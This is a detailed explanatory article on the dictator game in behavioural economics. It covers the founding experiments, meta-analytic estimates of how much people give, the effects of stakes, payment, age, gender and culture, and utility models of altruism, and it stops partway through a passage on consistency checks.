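# The dictator game: how it works, what people do in it, and why they give money away

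## The rules, the selfish prediction and the first experiments

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money between themselves and another person, the recipient, who has to accept the split. The two are usually strangers, they play only once, and they never learn who the other was. Economists use the game to find out whether people act fairly when nothing forces them to. A dictator who cares only about their own money would keep the whole sum, yet in most experiments the majority give something. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, puts the usual average gift at roughly a fifth of the sum.

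The game came out of research on bargaining in the 1980s. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran the first version in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (1986), where students chose between two ways of splitting $20 with a classmate. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues ran what became the standard form in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994), where dictators divided $5 or $10 more or less as they pleased. After many more experiments, researchers agree that people give but disagree about why. Dictators may care about the recipient, enjoy giving, dislike having more than the recipient, want to avoid looking greedy, or simply do what they think the situation calls for.

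### The game on paper

The dictator has an endowment E to divide and picks a gift x from 0 to E. The dictator keeps E − x and the recipient gets x, so out of $10 a gift of $3 leaves the dictator $7. A game in the technical sense involves people whose choices affect one another. Here the recipient makes no choice, so Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, call the name "a bit of a misnomer".

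In practice, experimenters limit x to multiples of a round amount, such as a dollar or fifty cents, and commonly pay both players a small fixed fee for turning up, on top of E. When the fee is the same for both, giving half of E leaves them with equal earnings.

The selfish prediction assumes that the dictator's satisfaction is u(E − x), where u is any function that rises with money. Each extra dollar given lowers u, so the best choice is the smallest gift the rules allow, x = 0. This result doesn't depend on the exact shape of u, the dictator's attitude to risk or their opinion of the recipient.

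This prediction depends on the players being anonymous and playing only once. If they could meet again, a selfish dictator might give in the hope of getting something back later, and nobody could tell from the gift why it was made. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) makes the general point that game theory deals with strangers who have no shared history and will never meet again.

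### The ultimatum game and the trouble with generous offers

Economists devised the dictator game to clear up a puzzle in an older experiment, the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another player, the recipient. They split the money as proposed if the recipient accepts the offer, but both get nothing if the recipient rejects it.

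Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by working backwards. A recipient who cares only about money prefers any positive sum to nothing, so they accept any positive offer. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible. This result is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best reply to the other's at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

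Without the qualification about unreached points, the ultimatum game has many other equilibria. These are Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own plan. If a recipient plans to refuse anything under $5 out of $10, the proposer's best reply is to offer $5, and then neither has a reason to change. Two entirely selfish people could therefore, in principle, split the money evenly. Theorists discount this case because the recipient's threat is empty. A selfish recipient who was actually offered $1 would accept it rather than get nothing.

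Real proposers offer far more than the smallest coin. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey of the experiments, report that proposers in developed economies typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and that recipients reject smaller shares fairly often. When the sums are larger, recipients reject low offers less often, but they still reject some. Cooper and Kagel describe a study by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth in the Slovak Republic, where the stakes ranged from the local equivalent of $30 to three months' average wages. Recipients rejected 26 per cent of offers below half at the lowest stakes and 14 per cent at the highest, while the average offer fell only from 45 to 43 per cent.

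A proposer who offers 45 per cent may think it the decent thing to do. The same offer could equally come from someone who wants as much money as possible and is afraid of a refusal. Hoffman and colleagues write the selfish proposer's problem as choosing the offer X that maximises

u(M − X) · F(X),

where M is the sum to divide and F(X) is the chance, in the proposer's own estimate, that the recipient will accept. A bigger offer leaves less to keep and raises the odds of keeping it.

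An earlier experiment by Kahneman and colleagues shows how much that second consideration can matter. Before they turned to the dictator game, they had students at the University of British Columbia play an ultimatum game over $10. Each student marked which offers they would accept, from $0.50 up to $5, and then proposed a division to somebody else. Between 63 and 81 per cent of proposers, depending on the class, offered an even split. In one group, 58 per cent of the students demanded more than $1.50. A perfectly selfish proposer who offered that group $1.50 would be accepted 42 per cent of the time and keep $8.50 when that happened, for an average of $3.57. An even split would bring in $5, provided that everybody accepted it. Since even a selfish proposer should prefer the even split, an observer who sees one learns very little about anybody's sense of fairness.

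This problem affects ultimatum data in general, not just the results from the Canadian students. Cooper and Kagel estimate that a proposer earns the most by offering around 40 to 45 per cent of the money, which is close to what proposers actually offer.

The dictator game deals with the problem by removing the veto. In the formula above, F(X) becomes 1 for every offer, since the recipient cannot refuse. The proposer now simply maximises u(M − X), so a selfish proposer gives nothing. If dictators still give, they must have some reason other than fear of rejection. Comparing the two games therefore gives researchers some idea of how much of an ultimatum offer is strategic. Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003), in *Bargaining by Children*, made this comparison with children aged seven to eighteen. They found that bargaining changes a good deal with age, and they attributed most of the change to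 preferences for fairness and a smaller part to bargaining ability.

### Selfishness and rationality are different assumptions

Economists distinguish rationality from selfishness, at least in theory. Giving money away therefore doesn't in itself make a dictator irrational, though people new to these results often conclude that it does.

As economists use the term here, a person is rational if they can rank the available outcomes consistently and they choose the one they rank highest. If they prefer A to B and B to C, for example, they must also prefer A to C. A rational person in this sense can want anything. Self-interest is the further assumption that the person cares only about their own money.

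Consider a dictator with $10 who likes keeping $8 and giving $2 best, keeping everything second best, and an even split least. Nothing in that ranking is contradictory. One can even write down a utility function for someone of this general sort. Let satisfaction be

ln(E − x) + a · ln(x),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that extra dollars matter less the more a player already has, and a is the weight the dictator puts on the recipient's money. Setting the derivative to zero gives a/x = 1/(E − x), and so x = aE/(1 + a). With a weight of one quarter and $10 to divide, the dictator gives exactly $2. This person is maximising as diligently as any profit-seeking firm. (The particular formula has its faults. It implies that anyone with a positive weight gives something, and plenty of dictators give nothing.)

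A dictator's preferences would be irrational if they formed a cycle, such as preferring an $8/$2 split to keeping all $10, keeping all $10 to an even split, and an even split to the $8/$2 split. A single gift can't reveal a cycle, because any one choice is the top option in some consistent ranking. To test consistency, a researcher has to watch the same person choose several times under different terms.

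List points out that the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, do not specify whether people care about other people's incomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, developed separate theories of play and utility. Experimenters who later tested the theory of play had to assume some preferences, and for convenience they assumed selfish ones. Every such test therefore tests a joint hypothesis that people play the equilibrium and that they care only about themselves. When the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the data do not show which.

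List has strategic games like the ultimatum game in mind. The argument is clearer in the dictator game, because the equilibrium half of the joint hypothesis hardly matters there. The dictator has no opponent to outguess and no threat to assess, and only has to know that $10 is more than $8. If the dictator gives away $2, it is hard to blame a failure of reasoning, so it is natural to drop the assumption that they wanted only money for themselves.

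The selfish prediction is that dictators give nothing, which is also the least the ordinary game allows. Any mistake a selfish dictator makes, such as misreading the instructions, therefore looks like generosity. Random error would push the average gift above zero even if all dictators were selfish, but it would not explain why so many gifts are exactly half. Selfish dictators might also give because they want something other than the cash, such as the experimenter's good opinion. Such giving would still be rational, and testing this explanation takes separate experiments.

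### The 1986 experiment at Cornell

Kahneman and colleagues had a broader aim than studying the ultimatum game. They objected to what they called the "nonfairness" assumption in economics. Textbooks describe an economic agent who obeys the law but does not pass up legal opportunities for gain in order to be fair.

They noted that economists hold this assumption with varying degrees of conviction. Some treat it only as a modelling device, which they would keep, whether or not people are selfish, until a more complicated model predicts prices and quantities better. Others think that many ordinary rules of conduct are suspended in markets, as they are in a boxing ring or a poker game. The most committed explain every apparently fair act as self-interest. Fair offers in the ultimatum game can't persuade this last group, who will always answer that the proposer feared a refusal. Kahneman and colleagues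 therefore needed a case of fair behaviour in which the proposer had no refusal to fear.

Kahneman and colleagues ran their experiment in an undergraduate psychology class at Cornell University. Each of 161 students had to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, who could not reject the division. The only options were to keep $18 and give $2, or to keep $10 and give $10. The researchers told the students that they would pay eight randomly drawn pairs according to their answers, and they took precautions to keep the payments private. The even split was chosen by 122 students, or 76 per cent.

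The number is much higher than almost anything that came later, and two features of the design probably inflated it. Students could give only $10 or $2, so those who would have liked to give $5 or $6 had to round up or down, and we can't tell from the data how many did each. The chance of payment was also low, about 5 per cent by Bolton and colleagues' estimate. Choosing the even split therefore cost a student $8 if their pair was drawn but only about 40 cents on average, which made it easier to be fair.

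Later papers have not always described this experiment accurately. List calls the choice hypothetical, which is literally wrong, since eight pairs were paid, but it is a fair warning about the size of the effect. Bahr (2009), in a dissertation that reviews the dictator game literature, reports a direct test by Martin Sefton, one of Forsythe's co-authors. Sefton paid all the dictators in one treatment (one version of the experiment) and only a random selection in another. Those who were certain of payment gave 22 per cent on average, and those who might not be paid gave 37 per cent. Sefton could not statistically distinguish the 37 per cent from what people give when no money is involved.

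The Cornell experiment had a second stage, which readers sometimes mistake for the original dictator game. Each student who had not been paid was matched with two others. If those two had made different choices earlier, the student had to decide which of them to share with. The student could take $5 and give $5 to the classmate who had split evenly, or take $6 and give $6 to the classmate who had kept $18. The classmate not chosen got nothing. Choosing the fair classmate therefore cost the student $1 and reduced the total paid out from $12 to $10.

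Overall, 74 per cent of the students paid the dollar. That included 88 per cent of those who had split their own money evenly (107 of 122), but only 31 per cent of those who had kept $18 (12 of 39). The gap makes sense if some people care about fairness and others do not, but a student who had just kept $18 could side with the fair classmate only by punishing someone for the same decision.

The design cannot separate reward from punishment, since giving up the dollar did both. Kahneman and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to know whether strangers would give up money over an injustice done to somebody else. Customers willing to do so could give a profit-seeking firm a reason to act fairly. They also repeated the second stage with a class of 32 students from Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, this time paying everyone. Twenty-six students (81 per cent) gave up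 the dollar, so the low odds of payment do not explain the original second-stage result. They ran no such check on the first stage, which is the one that matters for the dictator game.

### Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton

The gap did not last long. Robert Forsythe, Joel Horowitz, N. E. Savin and Martin Sefton, all then at the University of Iowa, had a working paper out by 1988, although the published version took until 1994. (Sefton's follow-up on random payment reached print two years before the study it followed.)

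Forsythe and colleagues set out to test what they called the fairness hypothesis, which holds that proposers in the ultimatum game make generous offers purely because they want to be fair. If that is true, proposers should offer the same amounts whether or not the recipient can veto the offer. If fear of rejection plays a part, offers should fall once the veto is gone. They ran the ultimatum game and the dictator game, which has no veto, under matching conditions and compared the results.

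Bolton and colleagues describe the set-up, in which dictators sat in one room and recipients in another. The instructions told them that a sum of $5 had been "provisionally allocated to each pair" and that the person in room A could propose how much each was to receive. Every participant got a fee for turning up, but only those in the paid version also got their share of the $5. Forsythe and colleagues ran both the paid and unpaid versions in April and again in September, to see whether the results would hold at a different time. They then ran another paid version with $10.

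Repeating the experiment in September was unusual for the time. Nobody yet knew whether a different group of students on a different day would behave the same way. When students played for real money, the results of both games in September matched those from April. The unpaid dictator results also held steady, but the unpaid ultimatum results changed between the two dates.

Bahr gives the main figures:

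| Version | Pairs | Average share given or offered | Gave or offered nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, $5, paid | 45 | 22% | 36% |
| Dictator game, $5, unpaid | 46 | 42% | 13% |
| Dictator game, $10, paid | 24 | 23% | 21% |
| Ultimatum game, $5, paid | 43 | 46% | 0% |

(For the unpaid dictator game, Bahr's text has an average of 38 per cent where the table has 42. The difference changes nothing of substance.)

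Real money made people much less generous. Dictators dividing imaginary dollars gave away close to twice the share that paid dictators did, and far fewer of them kept everything. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that the paid and unpaid results came from different distributions, which gave experimenters good reason to distrust dictator games played for pretend money. The finding also matters for interpreting the Cornell result, since three-quarters of the Cornell students gave half when there was only a 1 in 20 chance that their choice would involve real money. In the $10 game, where payment was certain and smaller gifts were available, Bolton and colleagues report that only 20 per cent of dictators gave half.

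Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 made no statistically significant difference. Dictators gave away almost the same share on average. The proportion giving nothing fell from 36 to 21 per cent, but with only 24 dictators in the $10 version, a test could easily miss a real change of that size.

Few dictators behave like the average one. Bahr describes the gifts as falling into two groups, one near zero and one near half, and reports that Forsythe and colleagues took this as a sign of two types of people, those who care only about money and those who also care about something else. The $10 game fits this pattern slightly less well, since 79 per cent of dictators gave something and the most common gift was $3. Cooper and Kagel report that zero was the most common choice in the Forsythe dictator data. This fits the $5 game, where more than a third of dictators gave nothing, but not the $10 game,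 so the two statements about the most common gift could both be right.

Because the gifts are so unevenly spread, Forsythe and colleagues compared whole distributions rather than relying on averages. Two groups can have the same average gift but behave very differently. For example, the average is a quarter of the money both when everyone gives a quarter and when half the people give nothing and the rest give half. Hoffman and colleagues report that Forsythe's group assessed five tests for comparing distributions, to find which best detected differences in this kind of data, and chose two.

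In the paid $5 ultimatum game, every proposer offered something, most offered close to half, and the average offer was 46 per cent. In the matching dictator game, where the recipient had no veto, the average fell to 22 per cent and more than a third of dictators kept everything. The $10 games showed the same contrast. The 1988 draft concluded that ultimatum offers "cannot be fully explained by a taste for fairness among proposers".

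The word "fully" matters here. The drop in offers shows that many proposers were thinking about rejection, but it does not show that fairness is unimportant, because dictators with no rejection to worry about still gave away more than a fifth of the money. Subtracting one average from the other gives a rough description of the two groups of students, in which about half of an ultimatum offer is fairness and half is strategy. This split does not hold for each person. Someone's offer could be all fairness, if they would give half in either game, or all strategy, if they would give half as a proposer but nothing as a dictator.

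An earlier experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, described by Bolton and colleagues, also supports the finding that the veto matters. The first player could split $4 evenly or take the larger share, and the recipient could refuse. In the later rounds, play followed the selfish prediction 30 per cent of the time when a refusal left both players with nothing, and every time when a refusal took money only from the recipient. The second result is puzzling, because Forsythe's dictators had nothing to fear from the recipient either, yet most of them gave. Bolton, Katok and Zwick later offered an explanation. The players in the earlier experiment had gone through ten rounds, and dictators seem to decide how much to give based on the money available over the whole session, not in each round.

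Werner Güth and Eric van Damme studied the same question by controlling what the recipient could see. In their experiment, which Bahr summarises, a proposer divided money among three people: the proposer, a recipient with a veto, and a bystander with no power. Proposers gave the recipient about a third of the money when the recipient could see their own share, but kept nearly everything when the recipient could see only the bystander's share. The bystander got very little in every version.

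*Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), tested the fairness hypothesis again using 96 observations of ultimatum games and 144 of dictator games from different countries. It found that the poorer the country, the less likely the data were to reject the hypothesis. The large gap between the two games that Forsythe and colleagues saw in American students may therefore be partly specific to rich countries.

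The dictators in Iowa may also not have seen the money as theirs alone. Hoffman and colleagues drew attention to the phrase "provisionally allocated to each pair". Read literally, it means that the money belonged to both players from the start and that neither had a clear right to it. A dictator who read it that way might have given $2 or $3 without feeling generous, and might even have felt a little guilty about keeping the rest.

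## How much dictators give, and who gives more

Forsythe and colleagues' paid games involved only 69 dictators. Researchers have since run hundreds of variations, and Engel (2011) pooled 616 treatments in *Dictator games*. On average, dictators gave 28.35 per cent of the endowment, a little more than the 22 to 23 per cent in Iowa.

The treatments came from 131 papers that had appeared by 2010. A paper that compares a plain game with one where the recipient is a charity supplies two treatments, each with its own average. Engel also recorded features of each design, such as who took part, how the experimenter described the task and how payment worked. The collection mixes plain games with many designed to push giving up or down, but its average is very close to that of the standard game. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, obtained the raw data from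 53 papers, leaving out games where dictators had earned the money or could take from the recipient. The 11,829 dictators who faced another person, not a charity, gave 28.2 per cent on average.

### An average that hardly anyone gives

Engel reconstructed the choices of 20,813 individual dictators from papers that reported enough detail. Of these, 36.11 per cent gave nothing, 16.74 per cent gave exactly half and 5.44 per cent gave everything. About 42 per cent gave some other amount. A dictator dividing $10 in whole dollars can give only multiples of 10 per cent, so cannot give 28 per cent.

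The average is low mainly because so many people give nothing. Those who give something give away roughly 44 per cent, if the overall average also holds for the reconstructed choices. The few who give everything supply nearly a fifth of all the money given.

The average gift drops by five percentage points if one dictator in ten switches from an even split to giving nothing, or if every dictator who gives something gives about eight points less.

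### Why the estimate can fall to 20.4 per cent

A meta-analysis usually gives more weight to more precise results. It weights each treatment by 1/s², where s is the standard error of the treatment's average, meaning the typical error due to chance. This makes sense if all treatments measure the same true average and differ only by chance, an assumption called fixed effects. With fixed-effects weights, Engel's estimate falls to 20.4 per cent.

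Part of the reason is probably how the standard error is calculated. It shrinks as the number of dictators grows, but also when the dictators behave alike. If nearly everyone in a treatment keeps all the money, the standard error is tiny and the treatment counts heavily. Treatments with little giving can therefore lower the estimate even when they aren't especially large.

The alternative, random effects, allows the true average to differ from treatment to treatment. If τ² is the variance of those true averages, each treatment's weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²). Suppose one treatment has an average of 10 per cent with a standard error of 1 point, and another has an average of 35 per cent with a standard error of 3. Fixed effects gives the first treatment nine times the weight of the second, so the combined average is 12.5 per cent. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, random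 effects gives the two treatments nearly equal weight, and the combined average is about 22 per cent.

A random-effects model clearly suits Engel's data, because the studies' averages vary far more than they would by chance if they all shared one true value. Chance accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variance in those averages, and the other 97.1 per cent reflects real differences between studies in participants and procedures. Dictators within the same study also differ in how much they give, but this figure doesn't measure that.

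Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, reanalysed 445 of Engel's treatments and got an average of 27.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 24 to 31 per cent, so we know the overall average quite well. But the prediction interval, the range in which the true average of the next study should fall, ran from 9.7 to 46 per cent, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular experiment.

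These calculations all weight treatments by their standard errors, many of which were wrong. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, checked the same 445 treatments and corrected 286 standard errors and 10 averages. The most common mistake was entering a standard deviation, which measures how much individual gifts vary, as a standard error. That makes a treatment look much less precise than it is. The figures of 20.4 and 97.1 per cent are therefore best taken as approximate.

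Grech and colleagues then reran Engel's meta-regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. They also added information on whether participants played one role or both. Some of the estimates, in percentage points of the endowment, are:

| Feature | Engel's original | Corrected, with roles added |
|---|---|---|
| Students | −10.4 | −11.6 |
| Children | −11.7 | −10.3 |
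| Middle-aged people | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Old people | +33.6 | +33.9 |
| Developing country | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Indigenous society | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Financial incentives | −1.0 | −3.4 |
| Everyone plays both roles | not included | −4.6 |
| Role unknown when deciding | not included | −4.8 |

Most of Engel's conclusions held after the correction. The estimates for middle age, developing countries and indigenous societies are not significantly different from zero in either version, while the effect of financial incentives is significant only in the corrected one. In the corrected regression, dictators also give less when recipients have their own endowment, when the dictators have earned the money and when the design can conceal their choice, but a double-blind procedure has no clear effect. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann had earlier checked Engel's results and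 found them robust except for the coding of the taking option.

### Larger sums

Experimenters usually hand out small amounts, so people may be generous only because it costs them little. Forsythe and colleagues found no significant difference in giving between $5 and $10 games, but doubling the amount is a weak test. Engel found that dictators gave a slightly smaller share when the stakes were higher. That finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may also differ in other ways.

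Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, included only experiments that varied the stakes within the experiment and paid real money. Across 18 comparisons, the share dictators gave was 0.145 standard deviations smaller when there was more to divide (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). If gifts vary as much as they do in Bilén and colleagues' data, this is a drop of about three and a half percentage points. The effect was close to zero in the ultimatum game, as one would expect if proposers also worry more about rejection when more is at stake. But the difference between the two games was not statistically significant.

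The small average effect may partly reflect small experiments. The median study's high stake was only $20, or 4.5 times its low stake. Larney and colleagues therefore related the size of the effect to the ratio of the stakes:

effect = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake / low stake).

Multiplying the sum by ten is predicted to reduce giving by about 0.2 standard deviations, or between four and five percentage points. Multiplying it by a hundred is predicted to reduce giving by 0.44 standard deviations, or about ten points, but the average dictator would still give something.

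The evidence for the hundredfold prediction is weak, though. Only three of the 18 comparisons involved more than a tenfold difference. Two came from an experiment in Bangladesh by Andreas Leibbrandt and colleagues, where the sums were roughly one day's and a hundred days' wages. The share given fell by 1.1 standard deviations in the ordinary game but did not fall in a version with a taking option. Each version had only 45 people. The relationship between the ratio and the effect is also significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045, against 0.09 in the usual two-sided test).

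Researchers can test much larger sums when the money is hypothetical. *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount* reports that the share offered fell in both games as hypothetical amounts rose. This agrees with the real-money evidence for dictators but not for ultimatum proposers, which is a reason to be careful with results from hypothetical stakes.

### Real money, imaginary money and lotteries

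In Forsythe's experiment, unpaid dictators gave nearly twice the share that paid dictators did. Later experiments have had mixed results, and the size of the stake may help explain why. For *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (2025), Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat recruited 1,195 British residents through the online platform Prolific and asked each to divide £1. They paid everyone in one treatment, one person in ten in another and nobody in the third. Average giving was about 42 per cent in all three. More than 60 per cent of participants split the money evenly, and only about 10 per cent kept it all.

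The researchers later repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants:

| Payment | Average share of £5 given |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% |
| One person in ten | 42.4% |
| Nobody | 41.1% |

In the £5 experiment, only guaranteed payment made people less generous. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that participants respond to the expected value of the money once it is large enough to matter. A one-in-ten chance of £5 is worth 50 pence on average, less than the guaranteed £1 that made no difference in the first experiment. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the £5 participants were about 12 years older on average, took part four years later and did not complete the risk and time-preference tasks that came before the £1 game. The comparison within the £5 experiment is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to treatments.

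Experimenters often pay only some participants to save money, so it matters whether this changes behaviour. Clot, Grolleau and Ibanez (2018) tested this directly in *Shall we pay all?* and found a very similar pattern whether they paid everyone or one person in ten. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report that Hamza Umer's meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of random payment in experiments* (2023), reached a similar conclusion for students in laboratories. The £5 result is evidence that partial payment does change behaviour, as is Sefton's early experiment, in which dictators gave much more when they might not be paid. Averages from lottery-paid games may therefore be somewhat too high, but there is little sign that they are too low.

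Another problem with unpaid experiments is that people may not realise they are unpaid. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave 299 people one of three sets of instructions and asked how likely it was that real money was involved. Fewer than 30 per cent of those told that the payments were "hypothetical" were sure that no money was involved. The figure was only 10 per cent among those asked to imagine the situation, and 70 per cent among those told plainly that the money was not real. Some studies that found no difference between real and hypothetical money may therefore have compared people who knew they would be paid with people who thought they might be.

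### Playing one role or both

In the standard game, only half the participants decide. To collect more decisions, some researchers have everyone act as dictator towards one person and recipient from another, so that each participant receives two payments. Others ask everyone to decide as a dictator and then draw lots to choose whose decisions count. Grech and colleagues classified 383 of Engel's treatments as standard, 31 as having everyone play both roles and 24 as leaving the role uncertain. They could not classify the other seven.

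Players who are both dictators and recipients have to guess how much they will receive. This matters most when the experimenter multiplies gifts. If everyone gives everything, the group ends up twice as rich when each dollar given becomes two, but half as rich when each becomes fifty cents. Grech and Nax had predicted in earlier work that even moderately altruistic players would switch from giving nothing to giving everything as the multiplier rose.

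The pooled data show a milder version of this pattern. In Grech and colleagues' preferred regression, playing both roles changes giving by −13.8 + 8.3m percentage points, where m is the multiplier. People who play both roles therefore give 5.5 points less than under the standard rules in the ordinary game, where m is 1, and 2.8 points more when gifts are doubled. However, an online experiment by Grech and Nax found that playing both roles raised giving overall, so the direction of the effect is not settled.

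These details can distort comparisons between groups. Grech and colleagues point to a 2015 study by Raymond Fisman and others that compared an American elite with a broader sample. The elite played both roles and the others played only one, so this difference in rules could account for some of the apparent difference in character.

### Students, children and older people

Most dictators in the literature have been young. Almost 95 per cent of the people in Engel's data were of student age and another 2.5 per cent were children, by Townsend and colleagues' count. Students seem to be less generous than other adults. They gave about 12 percentage points less in the corrected regression, which suggests that the average of 28 per cent understates what the general public would give.

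Children also give about 10 points less than adults. Bailey House and Joan Silk led a study of children and adults in eight societies, using a dictator game with one generous and one selfish option. According to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019), cooperative norms differ between societies, but children start to adopt those of the adults around them at a similar stage of development.

The estimate for old people, an increase of 34 points, is by far the largest in the table and would more than double the average gift. But Engel's data contain only about 600 people who are neither students nor children, and only some of them are old. Grech and colleagues warn that when few studies cover a category, what looks like an effect of the category in the regression can come from other peculiarities of those studies. It seems safe to say that older people give more, but the size of the difference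 is uncertain.

### Women and men

Engel found that women gave 5.8 percentage points more than men. Bilén and colleagues revisited the question using raw data on 15,016 individual decisions, which let them include experiments where researchers had recorded gender but never reported a result for it. This reduces the risk of bias from researchers publishing only striking differences.

Overall, women gave 4 points more than men. The gap was 2.3 points when the recipient was another person and 10.9 points when it was a charity. The charity gap falls to 8 points without one large experiment in which people could only give all or nothing. Both men and women also give more to charities, and this higher baseline accounts for part of the larger gap. Bilén and colleagues suggest that empathy may matter more when people give to a charity, and ideas about a fair split more when they give to another participant,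 but they can't test this with their data.

A gap of 2.3 points is very hard to detect. The median paper on the standard game had 130 participants, which gave it a 9 per cent chance (its statistical power) of finding a statistically significant difference if the gap was real. If there were no gap, the chance would still be 5 per cent. A study would need about 3,224 participants to reach the conventional 80 per cent power.

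Low power also makes the published numbers misleading. With 130 people split evenly by gender and a typical spread of gifts, a difference has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant. A study this small that finds a significant gender gap will therefore exaggerate it more than threefold. This helps explain why papers have disagreed for so long about whether women are more generous.

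The gap also varies with the situation. Doñate Buendía, Garcia Gallego and Petrovic (2022), in *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game*, analysed 136 experimental conditions and likewise found that women gave more on average, but they gave less than men to close friends and relatives. Women gave more than men in the Americas and Oceania but less in South Africa. These regional differences deserve less confidence than the overall gap because they need even more data to establish. The rules can matter too. In a representative American sample that Grech and colleagues describe, women were more generous than men when everyone played both roles, but less generous under the standard rules.

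### Beyond Western samples

Around 92 per cent of the people in Engel's data came from Western countries. More recent projects have included a wider range of countries. Molho and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, ran a preregistered experiment with 7,978 people, meaning they fixed their plan publicly before collecting the data. But their participants chose between a selfish and a generous allocation, so the results cannot be compared with average shares from games in which people choose how much to give.

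For a more direct comparison, Townsend and colleagues pooled 17 earlier studies that had used similar rules in a range of societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who until recently lived mainly by hunting and gathering. The average gift was 35.4 per cent, higher than in Engel's mostly Western data. This doesn't mean villagers are more generous than Westerners, because many of Engel's treatments discourage giving, and students give less than other adults. When the regression accounts for such differences, being an indigenous society has practically no effect on giving.

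Townsend and colleagues were mainly interested in the Ik, a people of about 4,000 in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who had lived with them during a severe famine, made them notorious in 1972 by describing them as loveless and utterly selfish. Half a century later, Townsend's team gave 120 Ik adults 2,000 shillings each, about a day's wage, in twenty coins to divide with an anonymous member of their community.

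In the plain version of the game, 30 players gave 23.3 per cent on average. Other groups heard that the recipient was in need, answered questions about spirits believed to punish people who refuse to share, or did both. Only the group that did both gave significantly more. Across all four versions, the average was about 30 per cent, close to Engel's figure.

The distribution of gifts among the Ik also looks similar to that among Western dictators. The most common gift was nothing, and the median was 25 per cent. The standard deviation was 24.6 percentage points, compared with 24.9 among the dictators in Bilén and colleagues' standard games. As with Western dictators, individual Ik differed from one another far more than their average differed from those of other groups.

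Townsend and colleagues concluded that the Ik are not unusually selfish, because their average in the plain game lies within the range predicted for a new study from the 17 earlier ones. That range is so wide, from 18.9 to 51.9 per cent, that only an extreme average would have fallen outside it. The Ik average was 12 percentage points below that of the other societies, though with 30 players some of this gap could be chance. The use of cash may also explain part of it. The Ik routinely share food and shelter, but money is scarce, and they often lack enough to pay for treatment at a clinic.

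## Altruism and the pleasure of giving

A dictator who gives money to a stranger may simply want the stranger to have it. Economists call this altruism and describe it with a utility function that contains both players' money:

U = U(d, r),

where d is what the dictator ends up with and r is what the recipient ends up with. The selfish prediction is the special case in which r makes no difference. The function leaves out everything else, including who held the money at the start and whether the recipient's share came from the dictator or from somebody else. A dictator who enjoys the act of giving does care where the recipient's money came from, and experimenters have used that difference to tell the two motives apart.

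### Three types of dictator in one formula

Predicting actual amounts takes a more specific function. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a form better known from studies of shoppers choosing between two goods:

U = [α·d^ρ + (1 − α)·r^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the dictator's own money. When α is 1, the dictator cares only about their own payoff. The parameter ρ, which can take any value up to 1, determines how much inequality the dictator will accept for a larger total. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the dictator comes to care only about whichever player has less, and so equalises the payoffs. Economists call these preferences Leontief. When ρ is 1 and α is one half, the dictator values a dollar equally whichever player gets it (the two payoffs are "perfect substitutes") and maximises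 the total.

The types behave very differently when the experimenter multiplies gifts. Suppose the dictator has $10 and every dollar given becomes three. The selfish type still gives nothing. The equalising type gives $2.50, so that both players end up with $7.50. The total-maximiser gives all $10, because that turns it into $30. The table also covers the ordinary game and a version in which two-thirds of every gift is lost.

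| Type | Maximises | Gift if $1 becomes $3 | Gift if $1 stays $1 | Gift if $1 becomes 33 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | d | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Equalising | the smaller of d and r | $2.50 | $5 | $7.50 |
| Total-maximising | d + r | $10 | any amount | $0 |

The equalising dictator gives most when giving is most wasteful. In the last column, this person gives up $7.50 so that both players end up with $2.50, and half the money is lost. In the ordinary game, the total-maximiser has no reason to prefer one gift to another, and could look selfish or perfectly fair. An experimenter who never changes how much the recipient gets for each dollar given can't identify this motive.

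Between the extremes, as ρ approaches 0, the CES formula becomes the logarithmic function from the earlier example, in which the dictator gives $2 out of $10. A dictator with this function gives the same share of the endowment whatever the multiplier.

### What counts as an inconsistent choice

Before fitting a formula to dictators' choices, Andreoni and Miller checked whether the choices were consistent with any utility function. They had each person choose repeatedly under different terms and looked for choices that contradicted each other.

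A dictator's choices can contradict each other. Suppose a dictator has ten tokens, each worth $1 if kept and $2 if given, and gives one. The dictator gets $9 and the recipient gets $2. Later, each token is worth $2 if kept and $1 if given, and the same dictator gives nine, so the dictator gets $2 and the recipient gets $9.

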